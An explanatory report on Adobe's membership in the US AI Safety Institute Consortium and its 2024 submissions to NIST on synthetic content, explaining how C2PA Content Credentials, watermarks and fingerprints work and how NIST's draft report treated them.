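# Adobe in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and its input to NIST on synthetic content

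## What Executive Order 14110 asked for and how content provenance works

Adobe, the US software company that makes Photoshop, took part in the federal government's work on synthetic content in 2024. Synthetic content is images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. In February 2024 Adobe joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It also sent NIST two written submissions while the agency was preparing NIST AI 100-4, its report on synthetic content. Adobe had a stake in the report because it had helped found the coalition behind C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content came from and one of the things NIST had to assess.

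### Section 4.5 of the order

The report originated with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order covered most of federal AI policy, from biosecurity to visas, and section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content. That section aimed to develop ways to identify and label AI-generated content, and to establish the authenticity and provenance (the origin and editing history) of the government's own digital content, whether synthetic or not (Federal Register, 2023).

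The work was to come in stages. The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days, until 26 June 2024, to send a report to the President's national security adviser and to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The report had to identify existing standards, tools and practices, and the further ones that research might yield, for six purposes:

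- authenticating content and tracking its provenance
- labelling synthetic content, for example with watermarks
- detecting synthetic content
- preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent
- testing the software used for all of this
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content

NIST said its role was to contribute to this report. Within 180 days of submitting it, Commerce had to develop guidance on existing tools for authenticating content and detecting synthetic content. OMB then had another 180 days to issue guidance to agencies on labelling and authenticating what they publish. If every office had taken the full time allowed, the Commerce guidance would have been due on 23 December 2024 and OMB's on 21 June 2025. The Trump administration had rescinded the order by the later date, as the law firm Paul Hastings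 notes. The council that writes federal purchasing rules was to consider amending them to reflect the guidance.

Section 4.5 placed no duty on private companies. But if agencies had to authenticate their photographs and videos, and purchasing rules followed, the federal government would become a very large customer for the makers of suitable tools. The section mentions watermarking as an example but names no particular standard, so the officials drafting the report had to decide which techniques to describe and how favourably.

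The order defines synthetic content as anything "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". It sets no threshold for "significantly", so a heavily edited photograph could qualify as well as a generated one. It defines watermarking as embedding information, typically hard to remove, in AI outputs. The signed metadata that Adobe had spent years on does not fit that definition, because it accompanies the picture and anyone can delete it. The metadata belongs under the first of the six purposes.

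### Adobe's interest in provenance

In 2019 Adobe co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, a membership body that promotes provenance technology and makes open-source tools for it. Adobe describes this history in *How Adobe designed its Firefly generative AI model with transparency and disclosure*, a case study it wrote for Partnership on AI, a non-profit with guidelines on synthetic media. A separate body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), produces the technical standard. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, according to its press release announcing version 1.0 of the specification (C2PA, 2022). Leonard Rosenthol, an Adobe scientist, chaired the technical working group.

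A record made to this specification is publicly called a Content Credential. Adobe has attached one to every image downloaded from its stock library since 2022. When it launched Firefly, its family of image-generating models, in March 2023, it decided that every Firefly asset would carry one with the model's name and a statement that AI had made the file. Adobe had therefore been using the standard in Firefly for seven months by the time of the order. NIST later assessed the standard and mentioned Firefly in its final report.

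A provenance standard is of little use if only a few programs can read it. Adobe wrote in the case study that "we define success as ubiquity", from cameras to social media. Official guidance favorable to C2PA would have helped Adobe reach that goal, which is a reason to read its advice to NIST with its interests in mind, though they don't make the advice wrong.

### A picture loses its record and gets it back

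The documentation for C2PA's lookup interface gives an example that shows how all the parts work. A designer illustrating a novel uses an AI tool to make a picture of a well-known monument wrecked by a flood. Someone else takes a screenshot and posts it on social media as news.

When the designer exports the picture, the AI tool writes a record, which C2PA calls a manifest, with an entry for the action "created". Under C2PA's implementation guidance, the tool also adds a source type meaning that a trained algorithm produced the media. The tool adds a hash of the file, a short code computed from its bytes, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. A certificate links the key to a named signer, and a checking tool looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list of issuers it accepts.

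If the person posting the fake news keeps the record but paints out the water, the checking tool recomputes the hash, gets a different code and reports a mismatch. If they change "created by AI" to "taken by a camera" in the record, the signature no longer verifies. They can write a new record and sign it themselves, but then their own certificate appears in place of the original one.

A Content Credential does not show whether its provenance data are true, as C2PA (2025) states in a white paper. A checker can only establish that the record is well-formed and that nobody has tampered with it, so a dishonest signer's false statement can still pass the check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a critique from April 2026, finds only two security claims in the specifications: that a checker can detect tampering with the credentials, and that it can detect changes to certain bits of the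 file. The second claim does not cover an "exclusion range" of positions that the hash skips. Some exclusion is unavoidable because the record sits inside the file it describes, but the critique argues that a sound system should catch a change to any bit, including changes to other metadata.

None of this helps in the flood example, because the record is gone, and removing it didn't require breaking any cryptography. A screenshot copies the visible pixels but not the metadata. Many platforms would have removed the metadata anyway. C2PA's early guidance already described this as common on social media, where sites re-encode pictures at new sizes.

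Viewers can't currently conclude anything from a picture that has no provenance record. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that deterring removal would mean treating a missing record as grounds for suspicion, which only works if honest content, synthetic or not, carries records too. Adobe wants this to happen, and wrote in its case study that absence would become a sign that something "deserves a second look". The two positions share the same logic but differ on whether the conditions are realistic. The sceptical view is stronger while ordinary platforms still delete the records of honest users.

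The designer's picture also has an invisible watermark, a slight change to the pixels that software can read. Adobe's version, TrustMark, holds an identifier. The watermark survives the screenshot and the upload because it is part of the image. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes how software uses the watermark to find the stored record. The software extracts the identifier, sends it with the image to Adobe's lookup service, and uses the returned record number to fetch the record from Adobe's cloud. The viewer then sees that the flood was made with an image generator.

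The watermark is only a number used to look up the stored copy of the signed record, so it is useless unless somebody keeps that copy. Someone could also transfer the watermark from the AI-generated flood picture to a genuine photograph of a flood. The lookup would then return a valid, signed record for an AI image, and the genuine photograph would look fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of deception a reversal attack. The report, which comes from Microsoft, another founder of C2PA, also cites research in which attackers removed watermarks almost completely with little damage to the picture.

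The defence against a moved watermark is a fingerprint, a code computed from what the picture looks like. Unlike a watermark, it adds nothing to the image. It uses a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same, or nearly the same, after small edits, whereas the exact hash in the signed record changes with any change to the data it covers.

A toy picture of four pixels shows the difference between an exact hash and a perceptual hash. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. The perceptual hash here has a 1 for each pixel brighter than the picture's average and a 0 for each of the rest. All the numbers are illustrative. The exact hashes are invented and shortened; SHA-256, the method C2PA's guidance recommends, gives 64 characters.

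| Picture | Pixel values | Exact hash | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 190, 60, 50 | 7c1e | 1100 |
| One pixel slightly brighter | 201, 190, 60, 50 | b093 | 1100 |
| Whole picture brighter | 210, 200, 70, 60 | 4fa8 | 1100 |
| Same pixels rearranged | 60, 200, 50, 190 | e265 | 0101 |
| Unrelated, nearly flat grey | 140, 130, 120, 110 | 19d7 | 1100 |

A perceptual hash is useful because it still matches the platform's copy, as the second and third rows show. It can also falsely match a different picture, as in the last row. Real systems use longer codes and better rules, and Adobe's relies on a neural network, but false matches remain possible.

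The service catches the moved watermark by comparing the fingerprint in the recovered record with one computed from the picture on screen. The genuine photograph doesn't look like the designer's monument, so the match fails. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* presents this as the reason to combine the techniques, since each covers a weakness in another. The argument is good for this attack but weaker for a small edit that greatly changes the meaning, such as a changed date on a banner, and leaves the watermark in place. A fingerprint that tolerates small edits may tolerate that one.

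A system can also search by fingerprint alone, without a watermark, as Firefly's first lookup system did. The picture must already be registered in a database, and false matches become more common as the database grows. Suppose two unrelated pictures match by accident once in a million comparisons, again an illustrative figure. Checking a picture against a billion records would then produce about a thousand false matches, while checking it against only the record that a watermark points to would rarely produce one.

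Adobe and Microsoft differ here, at least in emphasis. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting cannot produce high-confidence results and recommend it for manual forensic work. For the public they favour a signed record, or a watermark that leads back to one. Adobe, however, makes fingerprinting part of the automatic pipeline. Judging by the arithmetic above, both can be right, because checking one candidate is much easier than searching a whole archive.

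### The technology in 2026

When several companies sell watermarks and each keeps its own records, a viewer's browser, unlike the one in the example, may not have the location of the right records. C2PA has responded with a shared list of approved watermark and fingerprint methods and a standard web interface that lets one program send the same query to any provider. Its documentation also describes a service that would match a watermark to the store holding its record.

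Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc have demonstrated a working version, described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*. The picture carries two watermarks. One holds the identifier. The other, made with the open-source TrustMark, only signals whose technology to use, so the browser can load the right decoder and fetch the record from that company. The demonstration involved only two willing partners, and Young and colleagues still list how to run record stores, including whether to centralise them, as an open research question. They also warn against releasing watermark detectors to the public without extra safeguards, because an attacker can query a detector repeatedly while adjusting a picture until the mark disappears. Open code of the kind Adobe chose makes adoption easier but also makes such attacks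 easier to attempt.

The specification has also begun to deal with signers that can't protect their signing keys well. Young and colleagues regard records from an ordinary offline camera as low-confidence for this reason, unless the hardware contains a secure enclave, a protected area of the chip. With version 2.3, dated 5 January (C2PA, 2026), the coalition's conformance programme began to define security levels for signing certificates. Checking tools can tell stronger records from weaker ones, but how to show the public the difference is still unsettled.

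Adobe has moved from offering credentials to requiring them on content made or edited with generative AI. In spring 2025 it launched Adobe Content Authenticity, a free web app that let creators add credentials to their work. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's provenance work, told Creative Bloq that the task resembled building a two-sided marketplace, with creators on one side and platforms that display the data on the other. Adobe then announced a rollout across Creative Cloud, Document Cloud, Firefly and its business applications for August 2026. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, supported applications now automatically attach C2PA metadata to content that users make or edit with generative AI, and users cannot turn this off. The metadata can include the AI system and model, the time, a unique identifier and whether AI generated the content or only edited it. Adobe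 cites California's AI Transparency Act and the EU's AI Act as the reason for the requirement, and says that it does not cover older, non-generative AI features or add a visible label.

Adobe's help page calls this metadata durable, which is an overstatement because, as the page also acknowledges, whether the metadata survives outside Adobe's applications depends on the platform. The only watermarks the page discusses are visible ones that customers may add themselves. The rollout greatly increases the number of files created with a record, but it does much less for files that have lost theirs.

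Provenance metadata has also caused trouble for people who want no AI label on their work. In November 2026 the New York Times told its freelance photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027 on assignments, because its AI features might leave metadata identifying their photographs as AI-generated. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (anoni.net, 2026), the newspaper's email described AI working in ways "that may not be apparent to users". Even an accurate record of the use of a tool can mislead readers about a news photograph.

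Platforms may strip provenance data less often in the future. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, when amendments to the California act were still in progress, that it will require large online platforms to detect provenance data that follow a widely adopted standard and to keep them where technically feasible, starting in January 2027. A platform that complied would no longer delete the designer's record on upload, but the screenshot would still lose it.

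## Adobe joins the AI Safety Institute Consortium, February 2024

Two days after President Biden signed the order, the US government announced a new AI Safety Institute, led by NIST, at a summit in the United Kingdom. The next day, 2 November 2023, NIST (2023) called for organisations to join a consortium that would support the institute. The agency said it would "rely heavily" on industry and other interested parties to carry out its tasks under the order.

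### How an organisation joined

NIST's formal notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), required applicants to send a letter of interest describing the role they would play, the expertise they would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities they would use. Applicants had to leave out trade secrets, because NIST would not treat anything in the letters as proprietary. They did not have to declare a commercial interest in the guidance, and since NIST was asking for products, it was ordinary for companies that sold them to apply.

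NIST expected members to contribute some mix of expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure, and space for visiting researchers and workshops. The notice lists many useful fields of expertise, from AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems) to psychometrics and economic analysis. Content provenance isn't on the list, but it falls within the sixth of the consortium's nine planned tasks, which was to "develop guidance and tools for authenticating digital content".

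NIST said it would choose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis. It had received more than 600 by 15 January 2024, when it stopped accepting them, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The first list had a little over 200 organisations, so most applicants were still waiting or had missed out. Because the published rule was based on timing and completeness, a company's inclusion on the list is little evidence of what NIST thought of its technology.

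The organisations NIST selected signed a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between the government and outside organisations. Bodies that could not legally sign one could join under a separate agreement. Members gained access to discussions, shared research projects, and work on evaluating test systems and prototypes. NIST did not guarantee that it would use members' submissions or the products they proposed, and the notice mentions no vote on NIST's publications. Organisations could also advise NIST on synthetic content without joining, because anyone could answer its public requests for information and comment, as Adobe did in its two written submissions.

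### The first members

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024. NIST named five areas of the order that it would work on: red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and "watermarking synthetic content". The last phrase is narrower than the notice's "authenticating digital content" and, read literally, leaves out signed metadata, Adobe's main interest. It was probably shorthand for a press release, since the working group that followed had a broader name.

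NIST (2024) lists Adobe among the first members without qualification, and lists five other organisations, including the image-generation company Stability AI, as provisional members. The members included the large AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta), but also JPMorgan Chase, the tractor maker Deere & Company, the New York Public Library, the Free Software Foundation, dozens of universities and the State of Kansas's technology office.

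Other consortium members also had a stake in provenance. Of C2PA's six founders, Adobe, Intel and Microsoft were on the member list, while Arm, the BBC and Truepic were not. Members also included Digimarc, the watermarking company that later built a demonstration with Adobe, and Partnership on AI, which published Adobe's case study on Firefly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology were members too, so access to the discussions was not limited to companies selling provenance tools.

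### The working group on synthetic content

By June 2024 the consortium had more than 280 members and five working groups. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a slide presentation by NIST's chief AI adviser, lists the groups as synthetic content, risk management for generative AI, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The slides don't show who belonged to each group or what it was supposed to produce.

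LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI organisation and a consortium member, has published its own list of the five groups and reports that people from its generative AI community joined all of them. It calls the second group "Synthetic Data", which usually means artificial data for training or testing models, a different subject. NIST's name, "Synthetic Content", better describes what the group covered.

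The group's connection with NIST AI 100-4 is less clear. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* lists two sources of material for the draft: the agency's Generative AI Public Working Group and the responses to its request for information. The public working group was a separate body that NIST set up in June 2023, before the order was issued. NIST released the draft on 29 April 2024, less than twelve weeks after announcing the consortium's members, so the new working group had little time to affect it. The group had more time to contribute to the final version, which came out in November.

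The consortium met in person for the first time in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. Until then its members had convened virtually, as GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2025) notes. In its account of the meeting, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, the agency again includes synthetic content among the five areas of work. But the developments it picks out come from elsewhere:

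- a voluntary template for reporting on the risks of generative AI
- research on how to evaluate whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology
- an assessment of safeguards against the misuse of deployed models

NIST presented these as examples, so the synthetic content group may have produced work that the announcement doesn't mention.

### What is known about Adobe's part

In April 2024 Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel and chief trust officer, said in *Adobe on Fighting To Restore Trust Online* that the company had been "honored to advise on the development of important policy", including Biden's executive order, NIST's launch of the consortium and the European Union's AI Act.

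This is the most direct statement available from Adobe, but Rao does not say whom Adobe advised, when, or what it recommended. "Advise" could mean anything from private meetings with officials to a comment at the workshop NIST planned for prospective members on 17 November 2023. The claim is plausible, since NIST was openly asking companies for help, but it covers only the consortium's launch, not any work Adobe did inside it afterwards.

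Rao, a board member and former chair of the trade association BSA | The Software Alliance, published the article on BSA's website. The article promotes Content Credentials and Adobe's public standing, so it probably presents the company's role favorably. BSA was also a member of the consortium, so Adobe could have taken part in the discussions through BSA as well, but there is no evidence that it did.

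No known public record describes what Adobe did as a member or identifies a working group it joined, a project it contributed to or an employee who represented it. No source confirms that Adobe joined the synthetic content group, though that would be a natural guess given its business. Adobe's name appears in Tabassi's slides only in the credits for two pictures that it had licensed to NIST.

Some other members disclosed more about their participation. Besides LF AI & Data, the auditing firm BABL AI named the consultant who represented it at the members-only meeting in December 2024. The data company Scale AI's work with the institute is even better documented, though it took place under a separate research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the result, a set of 600 chemistry questions for testing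 AI models, and quotes the Scale researcher who worked on it with government staff. No comparable information is public for Adobe.

The silence about Adobe's participation isn't good evidence that it did nothing, because there are few public records of the consortium's work as a whole. NIST had promised in 2023 that this work would be "open and transparent". In May 2026 FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too strong, since there is a published account of the December meeting. But the account doesn't credit work to particular members, so outsiders can't tell an active participant from one that never attended.

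### After the order's revocation

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The consortium continued but lost much of its original purpose, since NIST had set it up to support the tasks in that order. In a new notice, NIST (2026) instead bases the consortium on a 2020 law on AI research, Trump's Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025 ("Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence"), and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

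NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's current description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls the centre industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

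The centre is a small office for that job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year and reports that it has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The article also states that the centre has stopped publishing its research, but it still publishes some material. According to NIST, the centre is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI systems help their users.

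The consortium had a quieter time. In March 2026 NIST (2026) still counted more than 290 organisations under its agreement and said that a "re-envisioned" consortium was coming. On 29 May the agency renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST gave it six task groups:

- draft standards for testing and evaluating AI systems
- tools for assessing AI risks and impacts
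- gaps in the science of AI evaluation
- the limitations of generative AI, with a view to its use in intelligence analysis
- documentation templates for AI datasets, models and systems
- chemical and biological security

None of these groups is about synthetic content or provenance. The documentation group is closest in method because its templates record how a dataset or model was made, but they don't track individual images or videos. The group on generative AI's limitations will study misinformation as a problem for analysts who use language models. Only the chemical and biological group restarts one from the old consortium.

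In March 2026, NIST was still planning work on fake media, including a programme called Guardians of Forensic Evidence. It would give forensic examiners a benchmark for deepfake detection tools, with a first release due that September. The AI Action Plan had recommended that NIST consider developing the programme into a formal guideline. The programme is about detecting fakes, whereas Adobe's work is mostly about recording the origin of files. It belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and is not one of the consortium's task groups.

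In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which implies that they had largely lapsed. It is unclear whether the task groups have met since then. The membership list, which NIST last updated on 20 October 2026, includes "Adobe, Inc.", Intel and Microsoft, but not Digimarc or Stability AI.

The list now has about 190 names, roughly a hundred fewer than NIST counted in March, possibly because some agreements had expired. NIST sent the new terms only to original members whose agreements were still active. Those members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The list does not show which of them have signed, so Adobe's inclusion shows that NIST counts it as a member, but not whether it has taken up any of the new work.

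The amended agreement will make members' contributions harder to trace. It limits their public statements about the consortium to fixed wording, which says that they are collaborating with NIST on AI measurement and that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send opinion pieces to the agency for clearance before publication. If Adobe has signed, an article like Rao's would now need NIST's approval. The agreement must also name everyone who takes part for a member, even informally, so NIST should hold a list of Adobe's participants if there are any, but the public list includes only organisations.

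## Adobe's two submissions to NIST and the April 2024 draft

There are few public records of the consortium's work, but NIST also asked for written advice through channels open to anyone. According to two NIST lists, Adobe replied to its request for information (RFI) on 2 February 2024, six days before NIST announced the consortium, and commented on the draft synthetic content report on 2 June. Both submissions arrived on the last day allowed.

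### The request for information

NIST (2023) published the request on 21 December 2023 and gave people six weeks to answer. Replies were voluntary and could be up to 25 pages long. NIST would put every reply on the public record and would not accept any submitted with a request for confidentiality.

The request covered three of NIST's assignments under the order: guidelines for AI safety and security, synthetic content, and a plan for global AI standards. The part on synthetic content repeated most of the order's list of purposes, such as tracking provenance and detecting fakes, and added further topics:

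- how well labels survive when someone manipulates the content
- whether small and large organisations can afford the techniques
- how malicious actors could get around them
- how the risks differ for AI models whose weights are widely available
- which approaches apply across the stages of building and releasing a model

In the request, NIST also asked about the economic and security implications of provenance tracking and about how long watermarks last, including in derivative works. It preferred "specific and actionable" information to general statements.

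Some of these questions were awkward for Adobe because it supports signed metadata, which doesn't survive a screenshot. Others suited Adobe well. NIST said the eventual report would look at the potential for "non-proprietary standards", and C2PA's open specification fits that description better than one company's secret watermark does.

Adobe is one of more than 240 entries on the list of replies. Respondents could choose their topics, so the list doesn't prove that Adobe answered the questions on synthetic content, though it probably did. Its comment of 2 June is more clearly about synthetic content, because NIST filed it under NIST AI 100-4.

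Advice in favour of C2PA could also have come from others who responded to NIST's request. The coalition itself replied, as did its founders Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. The think tank American Action Forum, in its response *Federal AI Action The First Step Toward NIST Guidance on AI Development*, urged the agency to build on existing tools, including C2PA.

### Adobe's public positions

An incomplete search found neither of Adobe's submissions. Copies should be in the government's online dockets, NIST-2023-0309 for the request and NIST-2024-0001 for the draft. Until they are found, what Adobe asked NIST for, and why, can only be inferred from the statements below, which the company made to other audiences at about the same time.

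In written answers to senators after a July 2023 hearing, Rao (2023) agreed that companies should explicitly disclose the use of AI. Rao pointed to Content Credentials, which let creators attach details such as their name, the date and the tools they used, and said Firefly adds these credentials automatically.

Adobe's Andy Parsons made a fuller case to a Senate forum on elections and democracy nine days after Biden signed the order. In *Written Statement of Andy Parsons* (2023), he argued for labelling content with its provenance, using technology that is opt-in, shows tampering and respects privacy. It is the closest of these statements to the RFI in date and subject, and probably the best guide to what Adobe wrote three months later.

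In slides it prepared for policymakers, hosted by the National Conference of State Legislatures, Adobe (2024) said it wanted governments to help with adoption, public awareness and implementation. It described creator identity as optional and conceded that the "vast majority of digital content doesn't necessarily require transparency".

That concession is hard to reconcile with Adobe's hope that viewers will look more closely at content without a record, which depends on honest content carrying records. Adobe could reply that it wants the tools to be available everywhere but used only where it matters, such as in news and elections. But then a missing record would justify a closer look only in those areas, and viewers would have to know which areas they are.

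By "opt-in", Adobe can't have meant that every part of provenance should be voluntary, because Firefly's credentials were automatic in 2023. All of its statements fit the view that the use of an AI tool should be disclosed by default, while the person using it decides whether to be named. If Adobe told NIST the same, it probably asked for guidance that favoured an open provenance standard with both of these rules.

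Adobe has sometimes publicised its advice to the government. Its *How smart public policy can supercharge AI innovation and fuel growth* (2025) refers to the company's reply to a later White House request on AI policy and sets out its priorities, which include Content Credentials. By then Biden's order had been revoked, but Adobe was still arguing for provenance in Washington.

### What the draft said about provenance

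NIST published its draft just over twelve weeks after the RFI closed. It opened the draft for comment alongside three other AI documents, with a 2 June deadline for all four (NIST, 2024).

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) divides the field into provenance tracking, which covers watermarks and metadata, and the detection of synthetic content. NIST reported that detection was 50% to 62% accurate on images that had been compressed or resized, as they routinely are on social media platforms. That is close to guessing if half of the images are synthetic. NIST thought detectors were better suited to analysts and platforms than to the public.

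Those results helped the case for provenance, but NIST was cautious about that too. It called the techniques building blocks and wrote that none is a comprehensive solution on its own. In its view, provenance tracking may help well-resourced, good-faith publishers secure their content. Authentic content with a full provenance record can still do harm, such as when someone presents it out of context.

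NIST identified two basic weaknesses in metadata: platforms often strip it, and anyone can alter it. A digital signature makes changes evident but doesn't prevent stripping. NIST also noted that an attacker can trick a signer into signing the wrong file, or change the information before the signer signs it. In both cases the signature verifies but the record is misleading. NIST was therefore too generous in one sentence of the draft, where it credited a signature with providing "confidence about the contents of the metadata".

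The draft's chapter on techniques covers C2PA, Adobe's standard, in less detail than the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). It mentions C2PA twice, first alongside IPTC as one of two bodies writing specifications for authenticity metadata, then as an example of a framework that focuses largely on images. NIST explained IPTC's labels for AI-generated media in a table and named Google, Midjourney and Shutterstock as companies starting to use its metadata. A disclaimer at the front of the draft states that naming a product or organisation does not imply endorsement.

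In the passage most useful to Adobe, NIST wrote that tracking by metadata is comprehensive only if the tool that makes a file and every platform that later changes or publishes it use "the same interoperable framework". This is Adobe's argument for ubiquity in general terms. C2PA was an obvious candidate for the framework, but NIST didn't name a standard in the passage, and it added that stripping metadata makes such tracking hard to put into practice.

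The draft also leaves a problem about consent unresolved. NIST warned that people who don't know their files carry metadata may reveal when and where they took a picture and with what device. It therefore recommended that all systems for recording metadata let users opt in and decide which details can be removed. Taken literally, this would rule out Firefly's automatic credentials and defeat the purpose of AI disclosure, since somebody making a fake has no reason to opt in. In NIST's own description of an ideal system, however, an AI image carries its origin and time of creation and only the artist's name is optional, which is very close to Adobe's position.

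NIST also cited user research that raises concerns about provenance labels. In one study, people had less confidence in media without provenance information. Other research found that people don't clearly separate the origin of media from its credibility. Labels would therefore reduce trust in honest pictures that have no provenance record, and could increase trust in misleading pictures that have one.

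Adobe's publicity in April 2024 encouraged that confusion. In the article on the website of the trade group BSA, Rao looked forward to people using Content Credentials to "know instantly whether something they see online is real or fake", which they can't do with a signed record alone.

### Who else commented on the draft

NIST received just under 50 comments on the draft, a fifth as many as it received on the RFI. Many of the commenters with a direct interest in provenance had also replied to the RFI.

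| Organisation | Interest in the subject | RFI reply, 2024 | Comment on draft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Makes and promotes Content Credentials | 2 February | 2 June |
| C2PA | Publishes the standard | 1 February | 31 May |
| BSA | Trade group for software companies | 1 February | 31 May |
| Truepic | Co-founder of C2PA | 2 February | 31 May |
| Intel | Co-founder of C2PA | 2 February | 2 June |
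| Verance | Sells watermarking | 2 February | 31 May |
| Digimarc | Sells watermarking | 2 February | 2 June |
| Partnership on AI | Publishes guidelines on synthetic media | 2 February | 2 June |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Civil liberties group | 2 February | 31 May |
| World Privacy Forum | Privacy research group | 2 February | 2 June |

C2PA and BSA filed separately from Adobe, but they aren't fully independent of it. *Copyright and Tech Paper Trail* (2025) records a panel discussion in which Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol said he had chaired C2PA since its founding. Rao (2023) wrote *Why AI?* as a member of BSA's board, the September before BSA answered the RFI.

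BSA has a wider remit than Adobe, though. In its RFI reply, BSA (2024) described itself as an advocate for the global software industry, and many software companies don't sell provenance tools. The search for Adobe's texts found neither those nor C2PA's and BSA's comments on the draft, so it is unclear whether NIST heard much the same view from all three.

### Durability and forgery

Verance, whose watermarks carry data in broadcast television, began the published summary of its comment by arguing that provenance is as important for non-synthetic media as for synthetic media (Verance, 2024). Adobe would almost certainly agree, since it had long promoted credentials for creators' ordinary work. NIST's draft allowed for both uses, but its title and most of its examples concerned synthetic content. If only AI output is labelled, viewers can't tell an ordinary photograph from a fake that has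 lost its label.

Verance also wanted NIST to pay more attention to watermarks as a way to make provenance durable, and noted that C2PA supports them. The company was selling a complement to signed metadata, so it had a commercial interest in this advice. The draft discusses watermarks and metadata mostly as separate techniques, but it notes that a watermark with enough capacity could in principle hold any metadata, and it recommends using more than one method where the stakes are high.

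Adobe publicly took the same position on durability on 8 October 2024, when it announced its Content Authenticity web app. It acknowledged that some platforms do not retain Content Credentials. As a remedy, it offered "durable" Content Credentials, which add a watermark and a fingerprint. The announcement came four months after the comment period closed, so it can't establish what Adobe had told NIST in June.

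Verance's last point was that forging a provenance record is worse than removing one. A forgery gives viewers a reason to believe something false instead of just leaving them uninformed. NIST had already partly taken this view in the draft, where it warned that forged watermarks could create a false sense of security and, once exposed, reduce trust in all similar content.

The ranking is right for a single picture but may not hold for the whole system. Platforms routinely remove metadata from ordinary uploads, while forgery takes effort. A rare, serious failure can matter less in total than a mild one that affects nearly every upload. The ranking also affects design, because a watermark that is easy to read and copy helps when platforms remove metadata but makes forgery easier.

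### Terminology

Partnership on AI's *PAI Comments to NIST Report* (2024) asked NIST to use the terms "direct disclosure" and "indirect disclosure" consistently. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a label on a video. Indirect disclosure, such as a hidden watermark or embedded metadata, needs software to read it. NIST introduced this distinction at the start of its chapter on techniques, then switched to "overt" and "covert" for watermarks.

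A Content Credential in a downloaded Firefly image is indirect disclosure. It becomes direct disclosure only when an app or website displays it, and Adobe doesn't control most apps and websites. If guidance didn't distinguish between the two, a company could count hidden metadata as telling the public that a picture is AI-generated.

Partnership on AI had also held a listening session for its stakeholders to inform NIST's work, so those outside the consortium had a way to reach the agency besides written comments.

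### Privacy

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) opens with the group's commitment to civil rights and to the "responsible and equitable" design and use of technology. This general commitment is not a position on C2PA.

The privacy case against provenance metadata is easier to trace in the comments that World Privacy Forum (2024) sent NIST on 2 June, the same day as Adobe. *WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance* summarises them as seven recommendations, with human rights as the overarching concern. The group asked NIST to address "digital exhaust" in metadata, the data people unintentionally leave behind, and to cover biometric data. It also called for codes of conduct for standards organisations, which would matter to an industry-led body like C2PA.

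Adobe and the World Privacy Forum agree that people should not have to put their names on their work. But a record without a name can still contain data that identifies the person. If someone films a protest and the record holds the time, place and camera model, anyone who knows who was standing there with that camera can work out who filmed it.

Making provenance records durable worsens this conflict. NIST noted in the draft that many platforms strip metadata to prevent such leaks. A watermark that links to a stored copy of the record restores the provenance but also undoes that protection, so Verance's improvement could put the person filming the protest at new risk. Asking for consent when the file is made helps only partly, because people may not see the danger until after they have published it. A better compromise would be to make durable only the facts that viewers need, such as whether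 AI generated the image, and to let people delete the rest from the stored copy as well.

The argument has continued as C2PA has reached ordinary cameras. In September 2025, Google said that its Pixel 10 phones supported the standard. *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (Goldman, 2025) covered a new report that the standard put privacy at risk. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines the coalition's opt-in goals, the redaction of records, and the caveats about durability.

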